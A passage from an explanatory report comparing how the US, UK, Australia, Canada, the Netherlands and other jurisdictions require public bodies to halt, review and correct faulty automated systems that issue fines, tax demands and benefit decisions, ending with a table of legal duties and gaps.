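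The US government's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 is closer to the AI Act. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose results are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must, where practicable, give such AI a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm. Since April 2026, they have had to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, unless a senior official has granted a waiver.

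M-25-21 also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, because its definition of AI excludes such software. It binds only federal agencies, so neither Michigan's unemployment agency nor the Colorado cities with faulty speed cameras would have had to follow it.

The UK, by contrast, relaxed its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. It allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person about it and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

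These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. HMRC, for example, could argue that the safeguards would not have covered its child benefit suspensions, because staff made those decisions. The courts would have to decide whether staff are meaningfully involved when they act on a flag before asking the family anything.

Australia has only part of its planned framework. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent law on automated government decisions, with a clear route to review and a body to monitor and audit the systems. The attorney-general's department consulted on the design in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers, including federal agencies, to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help to make. The requirement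 also applies to programs that follow fixed rules, but few people who receive a demand will think to read a privacy policy.

| | Duty to have a stop | Human review | Fallback | Notice to affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal directive | Not expressly | A person decides at levels three and four | Yes, at levels three and four | Before the decision in most cases, with an explanation afterwards |
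| US, M-25-21 | A fail-safe for high-impact AI, where practicable | Timely review and appeal, where appropriate | Not expressly | No general duty to tell each person |
| UK, 2025 Act | No | On request, after a fully automated decision | No | Yes, for a fully automated decision |
| Australia | None yet under the planned framework | Recommended, alongside existing appeals | None yet | Through privacy policies |

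Canada's directive and the US memorandum are instructions to government departments, not statutes, so a citizen may find them harder to enforce in court than the UK Act. None of the four is as clear as the EU rule that trading firms must be able to cancel all their pending orders at once.

### The Dutch debate about algorithms

The Netherlands has been considering whether to add rules on algorithms to its General Administrative Law Act. These would cover algorithms that follow fixed rules, which the AI Act leaves out. The government's reflection paper, on which it consulted in 2024, sets out several proposals. The Council of State suggested that public bodies should state in every decision whether they used an algorithm and where to find more information. It also wanted a ban on algorithms too complex to explain. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights called for an enforceable duty to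 explain the use of algorithms in each individual decision.

Amsterdam's regional ombudsman made the proposal most relevant to an emergency stop. He wanted a link with the right to complain, under which agencies would help their complaints staff spot problems with an AI system early.

Another proposal concerns the choices programmers make when they turn a law into code. *De A is van algoritme* (al Khatib, Lokin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Dutch unemployment law, under which a person must have lost enough hours of work and be available for work to count as unemployed. Software can calculate the hours, but somebody has to decide what "available" means before a program can test it. The article proposes changing the duty to give reasons and the law on policy rules (published guidelines explaining how an agency will use its powers). If programmers' choices had to appear in these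 guidelines, a lawyer could find an unlawful choice before it affected thousands of people.

Progress has been slow, partly because the government does not know which information would help people. In its *analyse internetconsultatie algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025), the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) reported that respondents to an online consultation supported new transparency rules. The ministry recommended more research before drafting a bill, including into what an agency must disclose for a person to challenge a decision effectively. It also wanted to know whether agencies could carry out the new duties. More research is reasonable, since a letter listing every rule in a tax calculation could be accurate and still useless to the reader.

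A draft bill by Six Dijkstra and Kathmann would make public bodies test risk-profiling algorithms for discrimination, publish the results in the national algorithm register and mention them in letters to the people affected. It also aims to guarantee meaningful human intervention. The tests could have exposed the bias in the childcare benefits model earlier, but the requirement would not cover the software that adds surcharges to traffic fines, because it does not profile anyone.

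Most of these proposals are meant to explain or test a decision. An explanation helps people contest a demand they received, but it doesn't determine who must stop the system once several people have shown that it is wrong.

### What ordinary administrative law already demands

Public bodies must follow the law when they use software, even if no special law on software exists. They may demand money only where the law allows it, and most legal systems also expect them to establish the facts and give reasons. An agency that knows a rule is unlawful must therefore stop applying it, whether a clerk or a computer does the work, and this duty applied to Robodebt from its first day.

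It is weak because it sets no deadline and does not require the agency to have a working emergency stop. It also leaves room for argument while the agency is unsure, which is when a stop would prevent the most harm. In practice, somebody usually has to ask a court to order a stop.

#### Interim orders

An interim order protects a person before the court has decided who is right. The exact tests differ, but courts generally ask whether the case has a serious chance of succeeding, whether waiting would cause harm that is hard to undo, and whether that harm outweighs the burden on the other side. In the Netherlands, a person normally has to lodge an objection or appeal before asking for an order, and doesn't need an order if the objection or appeal already suspends the decision.

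A claimant who has lost her only income can usually show urgent harm, but someone wrongly fined €200 will find this harder because the state can refund the money later. Courts may therefore refuse to halt a faulty fines system even when the total harm is large, because the harm to each person looks small and repairable.

In the United States, a federal statute also bars most lawsuits to stop the tax authority from assessing or collecting a tax, so taxpayers generally have to use other procedures. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the people suing complete relief. Stopping a practice for everyone affected now usually requires a class action or another route, such as asking a court to set aside an agency's rule.

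#### Cancelling a wrong tax demand in eleven jurisdictions

*Case 5* covers what would happen to an invented taxpayer, Mrs Lupin. A data-mining program flags her for fraud, and the tax authority demands extra tax and a penalty for 2022. Her income and the tax she paid were the same as in 2021, and the authority cannot explain the demand.

A woman accused of fraud because of a statistical flag could challenge the resulting demand in all eleven jurisdictions and would probably win in most, though for different reasons. Dutch, Italian, Spanish and UK courts would probably annul the demand because the authority gave no reasons. German courts would examine the evidence and give the flag no weight as proof of fraud. The scholars are least optimistic about the United States, where they think a court would be unlikely to reconsider a federal tax decision from the beginning.

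Article 41 of China's Administrative Punishment Law would also matter for camera fines. An authority must review what electronic monitoring equipment has recorded, and it cannot use an unreviewed record as evidence for a penalty.

The courts also differ in what they do after annulling the demand. Courts in Germany, France and Austria can work out the correct tax themselves, while in the Netherlands and the UK the authority normally has to decide again. Dutch courts can set a deadline with instructions, or let the authority correct its reasoning while the case continues. If the authority ran the same software again, it could send Mrs Lupin the same demand with a better explanation.

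Several countries require people to complain to the authority before going to court. In France, tax officials have six months to answer such a complaint. Some Dutch scholars defend the compulsory objection stage because it can reveal errors early when a system issues many decisions, but this works only if someone compares the objections.

Winning might not help her with other years. The German scholars note that the deadline for challenging earlier tax bills would probably have passed, and that the authority could no longer revoke them. An agency doing a look-back may therefore need a special legal power to refund old demands.

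#### Stopping a whole system through the courts

Annulling Mrs Lupin's demand would leave the program running. To stop the program, someone has to challenge the rule or law behind it, or sue on behalf of a whole group.

In February 2020, a Dutch court held that the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people for possible fraud, violated the European Convention on Human Rights. According to De Bellis, the court refused to order the state to disclose the risk model, but the state's secrecy contributed to its defeat because, without that information, the court could not establish that the intrusion into people's private lives was justified.

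In New York, property owners sued Nassau County after it used an algorithm to reassess their homes. *Case 5* reports that the court let most of the owners' claims proceed as a class action. Unlike an ordinary appeal, a class action can lead to a remedy for people who never complained.

### Duties and gaps

The table below covers the main legal duties, as of December 2026, relevant to an emergency stop for fines, taxes and benefits. "No general duty" means none of the rules compared above imposes one, though a statute on a particular tax or benefit may.

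| What an auditor should look for | Where the law demands it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A control that halts the system | AI Act, Article 14; M-25-21, where practicable | The EU duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and both leave out simple fixed rules |
| A duty to stop before the fault is proved | AI Act, Article 26 | Covers only high-risk AI |
| A duty to stop applying an unlawful rule | Ordinary administrative law | No deadline, and often no action without a lawsuit |
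| A halt to surcharges, bailiffs and other later steps | Some appeals; interim orders | No general duty to halt them for everyone affected |
| A service that continues during the stop | Canada's directive, levels three and four | The AI Act requires a safe state but does not define it |
| Review by a person who can change the result | GDPR, Article 22; the UK's 2025 Act | Can be avoided by involving an official, and does not pause the demand |
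| Notice that software made the decision | Canada's directive; the UK's 2025 Act; the AI Act for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Australia relies on privacy policies, and Dutch proposals are unfinished |
| Correction for people who did not complain | Court rulings on a whole rule, and class actions | No general duty to carry out a look-back |
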